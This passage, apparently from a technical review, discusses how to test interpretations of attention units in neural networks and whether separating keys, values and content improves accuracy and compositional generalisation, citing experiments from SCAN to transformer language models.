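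Another option is to select units by their effect on the score and label them afterwards. For example, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes one attention link, from position 8 back to position 5, and finds which features on each side raise the score. The key-side features are related to "large" and "opposite", which fits a task about finding opposites. Features selected this way are certain to affect the score, but their labels still need testing.

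### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how far a successful classifier can mislead. They trained small transformers to extract one digit of a number. The network receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and has to compute

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 347$, $B = 10$ and $D = 1$, this means dividing 347 by 10, rounding 34.7 down to 34 and taking the last digit, 4. The networks were right on 99.83% of new combinations of number and base.

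Going by the formula, a network might compute $B^D$, then $N/B^D$, and then the answer. Linear classifiers seemed to confirm this. At the token for $D$, they recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in $N/B^D$. A linear formula using $N$, $B$ and $D$ directly explained only 50% of that variation, so the result wasn't a simple consequence of the inputs.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from that token. When the output positions attended to the token, they replaced its keys and values with those from a second prompt. A second prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ never changed the answer, as it should have if the network were reading $N/B^D$ there. When the second prompt differed only in $D$, the network gave that prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore used only $D$ from the token, even though its activations contained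 $N/B^D$.

Part of this does not depend on training, since the same quantities could be predicted to a substantial degree from networks with random starting weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. An untrained network already mixes its inputs in many ways, and a classifier can use those mixtures. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network is therefore a good check for any functional group.

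The experiment covers only one route through the network. Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the output positions combine their inputs, and the formula's steps could still occur there. They also replaced keys and values together, so the result doesn't show whether $D$ affects where the network attends or supplies the content.

### Comparing matched inputs

Comparing two inputs that differ in only one respect removes many alternative explanations. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used pairs of nearly identical English sentences, one grammatical and one not, with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. In seven language models, they selected the 1% of residual stream units whose activations differed most reliably in size between the two versions.

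To check that the selection wasn't due to chance, they split the pairs in half and selected units using each half separately. For each phenomenon, the two sets of units overlapped by between 63% and 95% on average. When they randomly labeled grammatical sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the overlap was 1.03%, about what two random selections would give.

They then selected units on one half and set them to zero while testing the models on the other. The models' accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points for random sets of the same size. The drop for the selected units varied widely between models, from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek.

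Some of these units may respond to anything unusual in a sentence, not specifically to grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested this by replacing nouns or verbs without breaking any grammatical rules. The units that responded to these replacements overlapped by 13% with the units for agreement, such as between a subject and its verb. The units for different types of agreement overlapped with each other by 15% to 23%, but with those for other grammatical phenomena by only 6% to 8%. The agreement units therefore overlapped more with the units for word replacements than with those for most other grammar. They are probably partly grammatical, but that label doesn't fully describe what they respond to.

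Neither the selection nor the ablation involved attention weights, so the units may help the models judge grammar by supplying content or in some way that doesn't involve attention.

### Separating position from content

Averages over many inputs can also show what kind of information sets the attention weights. Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, studied networks with the plain dot-product score and split every hidden state into three parts. For the encoder at position $j$, after reading word $x$:

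$$h_j = \mu_j + \chi_x + \delta_j$$

The *temporal component* $\mu_j$ is the average state at position $j$ over all inputs. Subtracting it leaves the part that depends on the input. The average of this part over all occurrences of word $x$ is the *input component* $\chi_x$, and $\delta_j$ is the remainder. The decoder's state at step $i$ splits the same way into $\mu'_i$, $\chi'_y$ and $\delta'_i$, where $y$ is the word it has just received. The dot product of the two states then has nine terms, such as $\mu'_i \cdot \mu_j$, which depends only on the two positions.

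The simplest task was to replace each letter with its place in the alphabet, so that "B A C A D" becomes "2 1 3 1 4". The decoder's state was almost entirely temporal, and the encoder's temporal and input components were nearly at right angles. The score was therefore approximately $\mu'_i \cdot \mu_j$, which was largest when $i = j$. The input component had almost no effect on the attention, but it pointed towards the correct output word in the final layer. The network used one shared vector for both attention and output, and training put the information for each in a separate direction.

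Other tasks changed which parts mattered:

| Task | What determines the scores |
|---|---|
| Replace each letter | The two temporal components |
| Replace each letter and reverse the order | The same, but with one sequence of temporal components running backwards |
| Sort letters alphabetically | Mainly the decoder's remainder $\delta'_i$ and the encoder's input component $\chi_x$ |
| Translate commands such as "run twice" | Mainly the temporal components, with adjustments for particular words |
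| Translate English into French | No single term dominates |

Position can't determine attention in the sorting task, because the first output might come from anywhere in the input. In French translation, position helps more at the start of a sentence, before differences in word order and length build up.

The command "run twice", which should produce "RUN RUN", shows how a word can adjust an attention pattern based on position. Aitken and colleagues examined a network without recurrence, in which the state at "twice" can't contain the word before it. Based on position alone, the decoder would attend to "twice" when it produces the second "RUN". But the part of the encoder's state that depends on the word "twice" lowers the score for "twice", leaving "run" with the highest score. For example, if position gave "twice" a score of 4 and "run" a score of 3, and "twice" then lost 2 points, "run"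 would get about 2.7 times as much weight as "twice".

The recurrent network instead used content to solve the same problem. Its state after "run twice" was similar to its state after "run run", so it could attend to "twice" and still retrieve "run". An analyst couldn't tell these two solutions apart from the outputs alone.

Aitken and colleagues report that the temporal term, $\mu'_i \cdot \mu_j$, makes up more than 77% of the largest scores in the command task. This percentage is based on the absolute sizes of the nine terms, so it can include amounts that are the same at every position and cancel in the softmax. Better evidence for the temporal term's role is that applying the softmax to it alone also gave a roughly diagonal attention pattern.

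The averages separate position from content cleanly only when any word can appear anywhere. In ordinary text, if a word always came first, its whole effect would count as position. The method works for individual units as well as whole vectors, because each of the nine dot products is a sum over units. An analyst can calculate how much of one unit's contribution to a score depends on position and how much on the word. This only describes the network's activity, so it should come with an ablation.

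### Intervening on labelled units

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons by exchanging activations between prompts. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the value it has in "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". The researchers tested whole sets of neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept, and on most tasks these had about as much effect as random neurons. Neurons that the researchers chose because their activity matched the right words had a much larger effect, so the model did contain suitable neurons. No single neuron changed the model's answer.

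The same idea works for attention weights. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), one head attends from a point where a bracket should close to the matching opening bracket. RoPE rotates only 64 of the head's 256 query and key dimensions. The researchers recomputed the attention from each group of dimensions alone and measured how often the matching bracket received the most attention:

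| Dimensions in the score | Matching bracket receives the most attention |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 17.57% |
| The 192 unrotated dimensions | 15.27% |
| The 64 rotated dimensions | 0.041% |

This suggests that the head finds the bracket mostly by content. The researchers then replaced the matching bracket's key with one from another text, which had a different type of bracket at the same position. The average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063. Position can't explain the fall, because it was the same in both texts. Some attention may have remained because the replacement was still an opening bracket. Since the average was only 0.183 even with the head intact, "finds the matching bracket" describes only a tendency.

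Exchanging only part of a vector is riskier. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that intervening along an arbitrary direction can have an effect even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose a key has two units. The first is 1 for names and 0 for other words, but the query's value for it is 0, so it never affects the score. The second is always 0 in the key, although the query's value for it is 3. Normally, neither unit makes the score depend on whether a word is a name.

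An analyst might instead exchange only the part of the key that lies along the diagonal between the two units. When a name's key $(1, 0)$ is the source and another word's key $(0, 0)$ is the target, the target becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its score rises from 0 to 1.5 because the exchange uses the first unit's information to activate the second unit, which is normally inactive. The analyst may wrongly conclude that this direction makes the head attend to names. Exchanging the entire key reveals the error, because the score then stays at 0.

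*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that this is an illusion, arguing that such effects are real facts about how networks work and that interpretability methods ought to be able to discover them. That is reasonable if the question is what an intervention could make a network do. But an analyst who labels a unit by what it does on ordinary text should also show that exchanging the whole vector has an effect in the same direction.

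### A standard for labels

Lopyrev's catalogue includes a unit that responds to the ends of noun phrases, which makes a convenient example of what a good test would involve. The label should pass four checks:

- **Held-out examples.** The analyst fixes the label first, then collects new sentences from more than one source. The unit should be active at the ends of noun phrases and inactive elsewhere, and the analyst should report both kinds of error.
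- **A rival label.** "Nouns" would explain many of the same examples. In "the finance minister", both labels predict activity at "minister", but only the rival predicts it at "finance". Such disagreements are more informative than any number of sentences on which the two labels agree.
- **A random set of equal size.** The chosen units should predict the property better than random units do, and ablating them should have a larger effect. Where possible, the random units should have activations of similar size.
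- **A predicted effect on the attention weights.** Suppose the decoder's value for this unit is positive. If the analyst exchanges the encoder unit's values at "finance" and "minister" only in the scores, "minister" should lose weight to "finance". Making this prediction before the experiment prevents the analyst from fitting an explanation to the result.

The fourth check matters most when the claim is about attention, since a unit could pass the other three while only supplying content. The analyst should report the size of the effect as well as its direction. When Liu and Deng removed the features they had labelled key hubs, the median change in the average attention that later tokens gave to the position was only about 0.001, compared with about 0.00001 for most of the comparison features. Reporting only the ratio would have made the effect sound much larger. However, the average typically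 covers at least 50 later tokens, so it could hide a large effect on a few of them.

### The best evidence for each type of function

Researchers have measured how attention weights are affected by units or directions that carry content, encode position or switch a head off. The evidence for units that track grammatical roles is weaker. Lopyrev's subject and object units set the attention weights, but nobody has tested whether those labels hold on new text. The grammatical units found in large language models have passed tests on new text, but no test has shown that they affect attention weights.

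| Function | Best evidence | Direct effect on attention weights? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Lee and colleagues exchanged the parts of two keys that encode categories such as fruit and animals, which moved attention between them far more than exchanging random parts did | Yes | Some of the attention didn't move |
| Grammatical role | Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated units selected on other sentences, which reduced grammatical accuracy by 7.61 points, against 1.68 for random units | Not measured | Some of the units also respond to changes of word |
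| Position | Bushnaq and colleagues removed one pair of subcomponents from the scores, which destroyed attention to recent tokens | Yes | One small model, with individual prompts for the pair |
| Switching a head off | Gurnee and colleagues removed a neuron's output from the input to one head, which reduced its attention to the first token | Yes | A handful of examples |

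## Whether a separate pathway improves accuracy

Lopyrev's split network did better than his original one, but the split also left fewer units to compute the scores and made the output layer smaller. Other researchers have since tried the same idea in language modelling, translation and transformers, some with better controls.

### Why a shared vector might be a problem

Daniluk and colleagues suspected that using one vector for several jobs makes a network hard to train. A vector that works well as a key may not work well as content. For example, if a text lists capital cities and the network later needs the capital of France, the vector stored at "Paris" should resemble a query about France so that the network can find it, but it also has to supply the answer, "Paris". *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) illustrates the difference with a tiny memory whose keys and values can take any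 position on a plane. Training made the keys easy to tell apart and made the values store the content.

Gao and Xu (2026), in *Keyless Attention*, derive the gradients for a transformer head whose values also serve as keys. For the vector $v_j$ at one position, the gradient of the loss $L$ has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_i g_{ij}\,q_i \;+\; \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}$$

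Here $g_{ij}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score that query $i$ gives position $j$, and $o_i$ is what the head retrieves. The left-hand sum changes how much attention the position gets, and the right-hand sum changes what it contributes. In a standard head, the key receives the left-hand sum and the value receives the right-hand one. Gao and Xu conclude that the key and value then learn independently. This is too strong, because the values still influence $g_{ij}$ through how much the value at position $j$ differs from the others.

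Using one vector for both the key and the content causes a conflict only when the two uses push it in opposing directions. A vector with hundreds of dimensions can hold the key in some directions and the content in others, and in the letter-replacement task that Aitken and colleagues studied, networks learned this arrangement without a built-in split. With a fixed split, training can't adjust how many units the key and the content each get. If the keys need 20 units and the engineer reserves 100, the other 80 can't supply content. If both the key and the content depend on whether a noun is plural, the network has to store that fact twice.

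### Splitting the output into key, value and prediction

Daniluk and colleagues tested the argument on an LSTM language model that attends to its own last $L$ outputs. They trained it on 22.5 million words from Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 77,000 words. The full version cuts each output vector into three equal parts:

$$h_t = \begin{bmatrix} k_t \\ v_t \\ p_t \end{bmatrix}$$

The keys alone determine the scores, with the current key acting as the query:

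$$e_j = w^\top \tanh(W_Y k_j + W_h k_t), \qquad \alpha = \operatorname{softmax}(e)$$

The network then averages the values and combines the result with the part reserved for prediction:

$$r_t = \sum_{j=t-L}^{t-1} \alpha_j v_j, \qquad h^*_t = \tanh(W_r r_t + W_x p_t)$$

A final layer turns $h^*_t$ into a probability for each word. An intermediate version splits the vector into two parts and uses $v_t$ for both content and prediction. The shared version uses $h_t$ in place of all three parts.

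They also built a network with no attention, the N-gram RNN, which simply joins pieces of the most recent outputs and predicts the next word from them. The comparison sets every network at a reported 23.9 million parameters, not counting the input word vectors:

| Network | Hidden units | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 300 | 85.2 |
| Attention, shared vector | 296 | 82.0 |
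| Attention, keys split off | 560 | 78.2 |
| Attention, keys, values and predictions split | 834 | 75.8 |
| 2-gram RNN | 564 | 77.1 |
| 3-gram RNN | 786 | 75.9 |
| 4-gram RNN | 968 | 75.9 |

At first sight this is strong support for the overloading argument, since each further split lowers the perplexity.

### Why the Wikipedia result doesn't show that attention needs its own units

The hidden size nearly tripled along the way. Almost all of the parameters are in the final layer, where each coordinate of $h^*_t$ needs 77,000 weights, one for every word. Splitting the vector keeps the keys and values out of that layer, and the saving pays for a larger LSTM. The vector that predicts the next word stays about the same size (296, 280 and 278 coordinates), while the state that the LSTM carries from word to word grows from 296 units to 834. (By the published equations, 834 units would actually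 require about 25.6 million parameters, so the match may also be slightly loose.)

Results from the networks without attention suggest that the larger state matters a good deal. The 2-gram RNN with 564 units beat the key-value network with 560. The 3-gram RNN, with fewer units than the best attention network, came within 0.1 of it. More units didn't always help, though, as a 5-gram RNN with 1,120 units got 77.3.

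When the attention window is one word, the softmax gives that word a weight of 1 whatever its score, so the keys have no effect on the output and receive no gradient from the attention. The three designs still had perplexities of 82.2, 78.7 and 76.1 with this window. The complete split therefore lowered perplexity by 6.1 points with a one-word window, compared with 6.2 points when each design used its best window.

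With a window of one, the keys do nothing, so an improvement can't come from no longer using the same vector as a key. The extra units may have helped by adding memory. Separating stored content from prediction may also have helped, because these two uses of a vector conflict even when the window is one.

The other dataset gives little sign of a benefit. In the Children's Book Test, a model fills in a word missing from a story:

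| Missing word | Shared vector | Keys split off | All three split | 4-gram RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 53.8% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| Common noun | 59.5% | 60.1% | 59.9% | 59.8% |
| Verb | 82.6% | 82.2% | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| Preposition | 80.3% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Looking back through the story should help most with names and nouns, and the shared vector did slightly better on names. Daniluk and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. They also found that their networks attended mostly to the last five words, and they present the success of the N-gram RNN as their main finding. Because the task barely needs long-range attention, it is a poor test of how to compute that attention.

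### The same split in translation, at equal state size

Mino, Utiyama and colleagues (2017) kept the network size fixed in *Key-value Attention Mechanism for Neural Machine Translation*. They translated English into Japanese with 540 hidden units per layer and a dot-product score. The split network used 270 dimensions for keys and 270 for values.

They also trained a "masked" network, which is close to one of the comparisons missing from Lopyrev's work. It computes its scores from half of the dimensions but returns all 540 as content. At the start of training, the next layer ignores the half used for scores, because Mino and colleagues set those weights to zero. Training can then change them. The BLEU scores were:

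| Dataset | Training sentences | Shared | Split | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT'07 (spoken language) | 40,000 | 49.1 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| NTCIR-10 (patents) | 717,000 | 31.1 | 33.8 | 32.6 |
| ASPEC (scientific papers) | 843,000 | 29.6 | 30.7 | 30.0 |

The split network's gains on the two larger datasets were statistically significant, and so was the masked network's gain on patents. The networks had almost the same number of parameters, so these results are better evidence for a split than the Wikipedia experiment. A gain of 2.7 points is also much larger than the variation between training runs that Britz and colleagues measured in their own translation networks.

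The masked network recovered 1.5 of those 2.7 points without permanent separation. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the narrower score, which Britz and colleagues found could help a dot product, or from the different starting weights. The other 1.2 points could come from keeping the roles apart throughout training. That difference is uncertain, because Mino and colleagues report only one result for each network and describe the two as almost comparable.

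### What changes in a transformer

A transformer head learns how to separate keys from values rather than using a fixed split, which answers most of the objection about wasted capacity.

But the overloading argument still applies to the residual stream, which supplies the queries, keys and values and eventually the next-token prediction. Researchers can investigate this argument by removing the separation that transformers already have or by adding more.

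### Making keys and values the same

Language models store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while generating text, which takes up a lot of memory. Using one vector as both key and value halves this memory, so there is a commercial reason to find out whether keeping them separate improves accuracy, and by how much.

Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, trained language models from scratch on about 10 billion tokens. They also tested designs that keep keys and values separate but make several query heads share them:

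| Design | Perplexity, 300M model | Perplexity, 1.2B model | Parameters, 1.2B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queries, keys and values | 5.11 | 5.004 | 1,215M |
| Keys equal values | 5.27 | 5.128 | 1,123M |
| Queries equal keys | 5.36 | not reported | not reported |
| All three equal | 6.41 | not reported | not reported |
| Separate, with 4 (300M) or 8 (1.2B) key and value heads | 5.15 | 5.030 | 1,077M |
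| Separate, with 1 key and value head | 5.19 | 5.057 | 1,036M |

Making keys equal to values raised perplexity by 3.1% in the smaller model and 2.5% in the larger one. Kayyam and colleagues didn't match the parameter counts, but the last two rows suggest that having fewer parameters doesn't fully explain the increase. A model with a single pair of separate key and value heads used fewer parameters than the tied design and had lower perplexity. Having fewer keys and values seems to be a better way to save memory than making them identical.

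Making keys equal to values still lowers accuracy only slightly. Making queries equal to keys lowered it more here, with the same number of parameters, even though that change doesn't mix matching with content. It makes the scores symmetric before any position encoding, so the score from "it" to "dog" must equal the score from "dog" to "it".

Kayyam and colleagues say that sharing keys and values does little harm because the two are already similar in ordinary models, with a cosine similarity of 0.73 between their matrices. If they compared the matrices entry by entry, this number depends on each head's arbitrary query-key coordinates, so it is hard to interpret. Their benchmark results are also weak evidence, because both 1.2-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on several tests. The model with separate keys and values averaged 36.4%, and the one without averaged 36.0%.

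In small image classifiers, the tied designs did about as well as the standard one. On TinyImageNet, the model with a single matrix for all three roles was the most accurate, at 38.1% against 33.1%, although Kayyam and colleagues trained each of these models only once.

Gao and Xu also compute scores directly against the values, but pass each query through an extra matrix:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(W_R W_Q x_i)^\top (W_V x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

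A head of this kind can match only on directions that its values also read. In one 12-layer comparison, it did better than setting keys equal to values, even though both designs can compute the same functions, since a single matrix can replace the product $W_R W_Q$. The extra matrix must have made the network easier to train.

The results depend on how much text the models were trained on. With several passes over a 30-million-token dataset, the shared design had a perplexity (lower is better) of 33.84 against 33.71 for standard attention in a 12-layer model, and 33.26 against 33.50 in a 36-layer one. These are averages over three seeds (random starting points for training), and neither difference was statistically significant. The shared design also did better in single comparisons on three other architectures. But when Gao and Xu trained a model with a 3-billion-parameter architecture on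 one pass through about a billion tokens, which is closer to how companies train language models, the shared design was 3.9% worse, at 25.80 against 24.83. Gao and Xu attribute this gap to slower training. The constraint may also help on small datasets by limiting overfitting.

A partial separation may be enough. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025), in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, take half of each key from the value and compute the other half separately, applying RoPE only to the separate half. Perplexity was 10.12 at 1.47 billion parameters and 11.2 at 876 million, against 10.20 and 11.3 for a comparable design with separate keys and values. Differences of less than 1% can easily be noise. In *Invertible Query-Key Coupling Composes with Attention Mechanisms* (2026), three runs of one design ranged from 19.65 to 19.80, a spread of 0.8%. The safest reading is that taking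 half of each key from the value does very little harm to accuracy.

Recent large models have adopted this kind of sharing. Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, reports that the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 uses unified keys and values in the 10 of its 60 layers that attend to the whole text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers in which each stored entry is both key and value, but a separate component, the "lightning indexer", first chooses which entries the layer may attend to. The two roles therefore share vectors, but part of the selection is still computed separately. These models show that a strong system can use sharing, but not whether it would have been more accurate without it.

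### How much room the keys need

Even if separation helps, the parts needn't be the same size. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Sigma*, trained models of about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and removed either key heads or value heads. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks:

| Starting point | Fewer value heads | Fewer key heads |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of each: 52.40 | 16 value heads: 51.74 | 16 key heads: 52.83 |
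| 16 of each: 52.14 | 4 value heads: 51.76 | 4 key heads: 51.97 |
| 4 of each: 51.66 | 1 value head: 51.03 | 1 key head: 51.67 |

Removing value heads did more harm every time. Halving the dimension of each key changed the average by between −0.08 and +0.26 points. An extra layer expanded the shortened keys before the model computed the scores, so halving them reduced what the model stored but not the dimension used to compute the scores. The individual differences are small, but they fit the finding in *Loki* (2024) that, in trained Llama models, most of the variation in queries and keys lies in relatively few dimensions, while values use nearly all of theirs.

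The number of query and key dimensions a model needs depends on the task. In *ZETA* (2025), transformers looked up stored pairs almost perfectly with only two. Ordinary text requires more. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces the attention layers of Pythia-160M with a sparse version, which performed much worse at a fixed parameter budget when it had fewer than 64 query-key dimensions. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) reports diminishing returns from larger query-key dimensions in Llama-3-8B.

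Daniluk and colleagues' equal thirds therefore probably gave the keys too large a share, and an uneven split like Lopyrev's looks more sensible. If an equal split failed, that would be only weak evidence against separation.

### Giving scores and content different inputs

Wang (2026), in *Role-Decoupled Attention Residuals*, adds separation instead of removing it. Wang starts from a design in which each layer reads a weighted average of earlier states $s_i$, with weights from a softmax, instead of the usual running sum. In the original design, queries, keys and values all come from one average. Wang gives the values their own:

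$$h^{QK} = \sum_i \beta^{QK}_i s_i, \qquad h^{V} = \sum_i \beta^{V}_i s_i$$

For example, a layer can then compute its attention weights mostly from early states and retrieve content from later ones. The change adds one learned vector per layer, which is less than 0.01% of the parameters.

Wang trained both designs on 2 billion tokens, using five seeds for each of two model sizes. In each pair, the two models had the same starting weights and saw the data in the same order:

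| Model | Average reduction in loss | Reduction in perplexity | Pairs improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120M parameters | 0.0301 | 2.97% | 5 of 5 |
| 343M parameters | 0.0247 | 2.43% | 5 of 5 |

This is the best-controlled evidence that separation improves accuracy. Wang also tested some alternative explanations with one seed after 0.5 billion tokens. In the smaller model, the loss was 3.5416 with one shared average and 3.4994 with two. Computing two averages and then merging them gave 3.5410, and using fixed, equal weights for the values' average gave 3.5393, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

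But the advantage shrank during training. In the larger model it fell from 0.0664 after 0.25 billion tokens to 0.0247 after 2 billion, and commercial models train on thousands of times more text. The new design was also about 10% slower in the matched speed tests, so some of the advantage would disappear if both designs trained for the same amount of time. Most of the larger models with separate averages ran on different low-level code from the models they were compared with, which Wang acknowledges as a possible confound.

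The second average might also help simply because it lets a layer draw on two mixtures of earlier states instead of one, however the layer divides them up. Wang's controls don't test this with a network whose two averages serve different heads instead of different roles.

None of these experiments uses a transformer language model that keeps attention scores and content in entirely separate streams through every layer. Russin and colleagues separated the two streams entirely, but in a small recurrent model.

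### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test changes only whether the same units do both jobs. For a recurrent network like Lopyrev's, with 600 units in its top layer, three versions would be enough:

| Version | Units in the score | Units in the content |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | all 600 | all 600 |
| Overlapping | 50 | 550, including those 50 |
| Split | 50 | the other 550 |

The overlapping and split versions have the same state size, score dimension and number of parameters, so if the split version is more accurate, separating the roles is the likely reason. The difference in accuracy between the shared and overlapping versions measures the effect of everything else that Lopyrev changed. Dividing each score by the square root of the score dimension would keep the scores at a similar scale. The researcher should also tune the learning rate separately for each version.

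For a transformer, the equivalent is to give every layer two inputs. One version computes queries and keys from the first input and values from the second. The other computes queries, keys and values from the first input in half of the heads and from the second input in the rest. Both versions have the same parameters and receive the same information, so they differ only in whether the inputs are assigned by role or by head.

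Each version needs several seeds, paired as in Wang's experiment. If the differences between pairs have standard deviation $\sigma$, the 95% confidence interval extends $t\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ to either side of the average, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $t$ comes from Student's distribution. In Wang's larger model, $\sigma$ was 0.012. Five pairs give an interval of ±0.015, which is narrow enough to distinguish the improvement of 0.0247 from zero. Three pairs with the same $\sigma$ would give ±0.030, which is too wide.

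The researcher should also train each version with every attention weight fixed at the same value. If the split helps by improving attention, it should lose its advantage in this test. The split in Daniluk and colleagues' networks kept nearly all of its advantage even when attention had only one word to weight.

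## Whether a separate pathway improves robustness and interpretability

Most of the accuracy experiments tested networks on text much like their training data. A separate pathway might matter more for *robustness*, which here means accuracy on inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as familiar words in new combinations. The two most relevant papers, one by Russin and colleagues and the other *Transcoding compositionally* (Korrel, Dankers and colleagues, 2019), report no tests of robustness to noise, misspellings or adversarial inputs (inputs designed to cause errors).

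### Learning to use "jump" from a single command

Russin and colleagues tested their network on SCAN, a dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. It pairs 20,910 commands, all from a simple grammar with 13 words, with sequences of actions. "Jump after walk left twice", for example, becomes LTURN WALK LTURN WALK JUMP. Researchers divide the commands into training and test sets in several ways:

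- In the simple split, the division is random.
- In the length split, the network trains on commands that need at most 22 actions and then has to carry out longer ones.
- In the add-jump split, "jump" appears in training only as a command on its own. The network sees "walk twice" and "run around left" in training, and the test set contains "jump twice" and "jump around left".
- In the template splits, a phrase such as "around right" never follows a verb in training.

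The add-jump split is hard for a network that uses the same vector for a word in both attention and output. Its vector for "jump" in "jump twice" also contains information about "twice", and the output layer was never trained to translate that mixture. In Russin and colleagues' network, the context-free vector for "jump" is the same in "jump twice" as in "jump" alone. The recurrent stream that sets the attention weights processes "jump" in "jump twice" in the same context as "walk" in "walk twice", so the network can attend to both words in the same way.

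The table gives average accuracies in per cent. Its last two rows are variants of the design:

| Network | Simple | Length | "Turn left" held out | "Jump" held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU with attention | 100.0 | 18.1 | 59.1 | 12.5 |
| Convolutional network | 100.0 | not reported | not reported | 69.2 |
| Separate streams | 100.0 | 15.2 | 99.9 | 78.4 |
| Word order allowed into the content | 99.3 | 13.1 | 99.4 | 42.3 |
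| Attention stream also reaches the output | 99.3 | 15.2 | 98.2 | 88.7 |

For "jump", Russin and colleagues emphasise the median over 25 runs, which was 91.0%. Most runs were nearly perfect, but a few failed badly, so the mean was only 78.4%. The mean is fairer to compare because the other results are also means. It is far above the 12.5% of the GRU with attention, but only 9 points above the convolutional network, which didn't use this design. Other researchers trained both of those networks, so their sizes and settings also differed.

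An ordinary network can also learn to use "jump" correctly, but it needs a little more data. When the training set included two randomly chosen commands containing "jump", the separated network averaged almost exactly 100% and the GRU with attention 67.8%. With 32 such commands, the GRU reached 99.6%.

### What produced the improvement

The two variants help to show which part of the design matters. In one, a second recurrent network reads the sentence and produces the content vectors, so they depend on word order and context. Accuracy on "jump" fell to 42.3%. In the other, the output layer also receives the average of the recurrent stream's vectors, and accuracy was 88.7%.

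The first variant still uses separate units for the weights and the content, while the second lets the units that set the weights supply content as well. The first did badly and the second did well, the opposite of what we would expect if the improvement came from keeping those units apart. The improvement seems to depend instead on having a context-free vector for each word. Russin and colleagues similarly conclude that the separation needn't be strict as long as the output layer can use such vectors.

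A version with a small nonlinear network in place of the linear output layer averaged 84.4% on "jump", so the design doesn't depend on a very simple output layer.

These comparisons are uncertain because each variant had only five runs and the results varied widely. A rough t-test of 42.3% against the 25 runs of the original design gives a p-value of about 0.07. The second variant's 88.7% doesn't show an improvement either, because the original design averaged 78.4% in those 25 runs but 91.1% in an earlier set.

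### Splits where the design didn't help

The separated network was slightly worse than the GRU with attention on longer outputs. Each of its actions depends only on the attention weights and the word vectors, and every word in the long commands is familiar from training, so the errors must come from the weights. Context-free word vectors can't help the recurrent stream attend correctly at the thirtieth action if it was never trained past the twenty-second.

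The template splits gave mixed results. When training left out verbs followed by "right", the separated network got 99.1% of the test commands correct, compared with 23.5% for an LSTM. It also did better on "around right", at 28.9% compared with 2.5%, though its accuracy varied widely between runs. On "opposite right" it did much worse than the LSTM, at 10.5% compared with 47.6%.

### Similar results with lookup tables

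Korrel and colleagues built a related network, seq2attn. It computes the attention weights from the encoder's hidden states but retrieves the original word vectors, which don't depend on context. The decoder doesn't receive the encoder's final state, so nearly all its information about the input comes through attention.

The network differs from an ordinary one in three other ways. A separate recurrent module computes the attention weights, attention selects exactly one word at each step, and the network multiplies the decoder's state elementwise by the retrieved vector.

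On the lookup-table task, seq2attn was perfect on every test. Attentive guidance had already improved accuracy on this task without a new pathway, but it requires a target position for every output, and seq2attn doesn't. Korrel and colleagues also added its components to an ordinary network separately. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

| Added to the ordinary network | New strings | New pairs of tables | Pairs with a table never combined in training |
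|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.3 | 43.3 | 7.9 |
| Context-free content | 82.5 | 85.4 | 31.1 |
| Separate module for the weights | 43.3 | 47.4 | 4.0 |
| Selecting one word at a time | 34.2 | 38.5 | 8.2 |
| Multiplying the decoder's state | 85.8 | 91.7 | 30.0 |
| Context-free content and separate module | 100.0 | 100.0 | 41.5 |
| All four | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

This agrees with what Russin and colleagues found. Context-free content helped a lot by itself, and a separate module for the weights hardly did. But multiplying the decoder's state helped about as much as context-free content, and only the complete design solved the hardest test. (The first row comes from a network with its own best settings, so it isn't an exact baseline for the others.)

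Korrel and colleagues also tested seq2attn on SCAN commands containing "jump around right". When no verb had appeared with "around right" in training, seq2attn's accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary network with attention. When training included all the commands with "look around right", both reached about 95%. As with "jump", seq2attn's advantage was largest when examples were scarce. With 16 examples, it came within about 5 percentage points of its best accuracy, whereas the ordinary network improved by about 50 points between 16 and 512 examples.

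A preference for general rules is useful when exceptions in the data are errors, but harmful when they are real, as with irregular verbs. Korrel and colleagues changed the correct answer for three of the eight strings used with one pair of tables. Early in training, seq2attn often gave the regular answer for all eight strings, and it memorised the exceptions only later. The ordinary network did not show as strong a tendency to do this.

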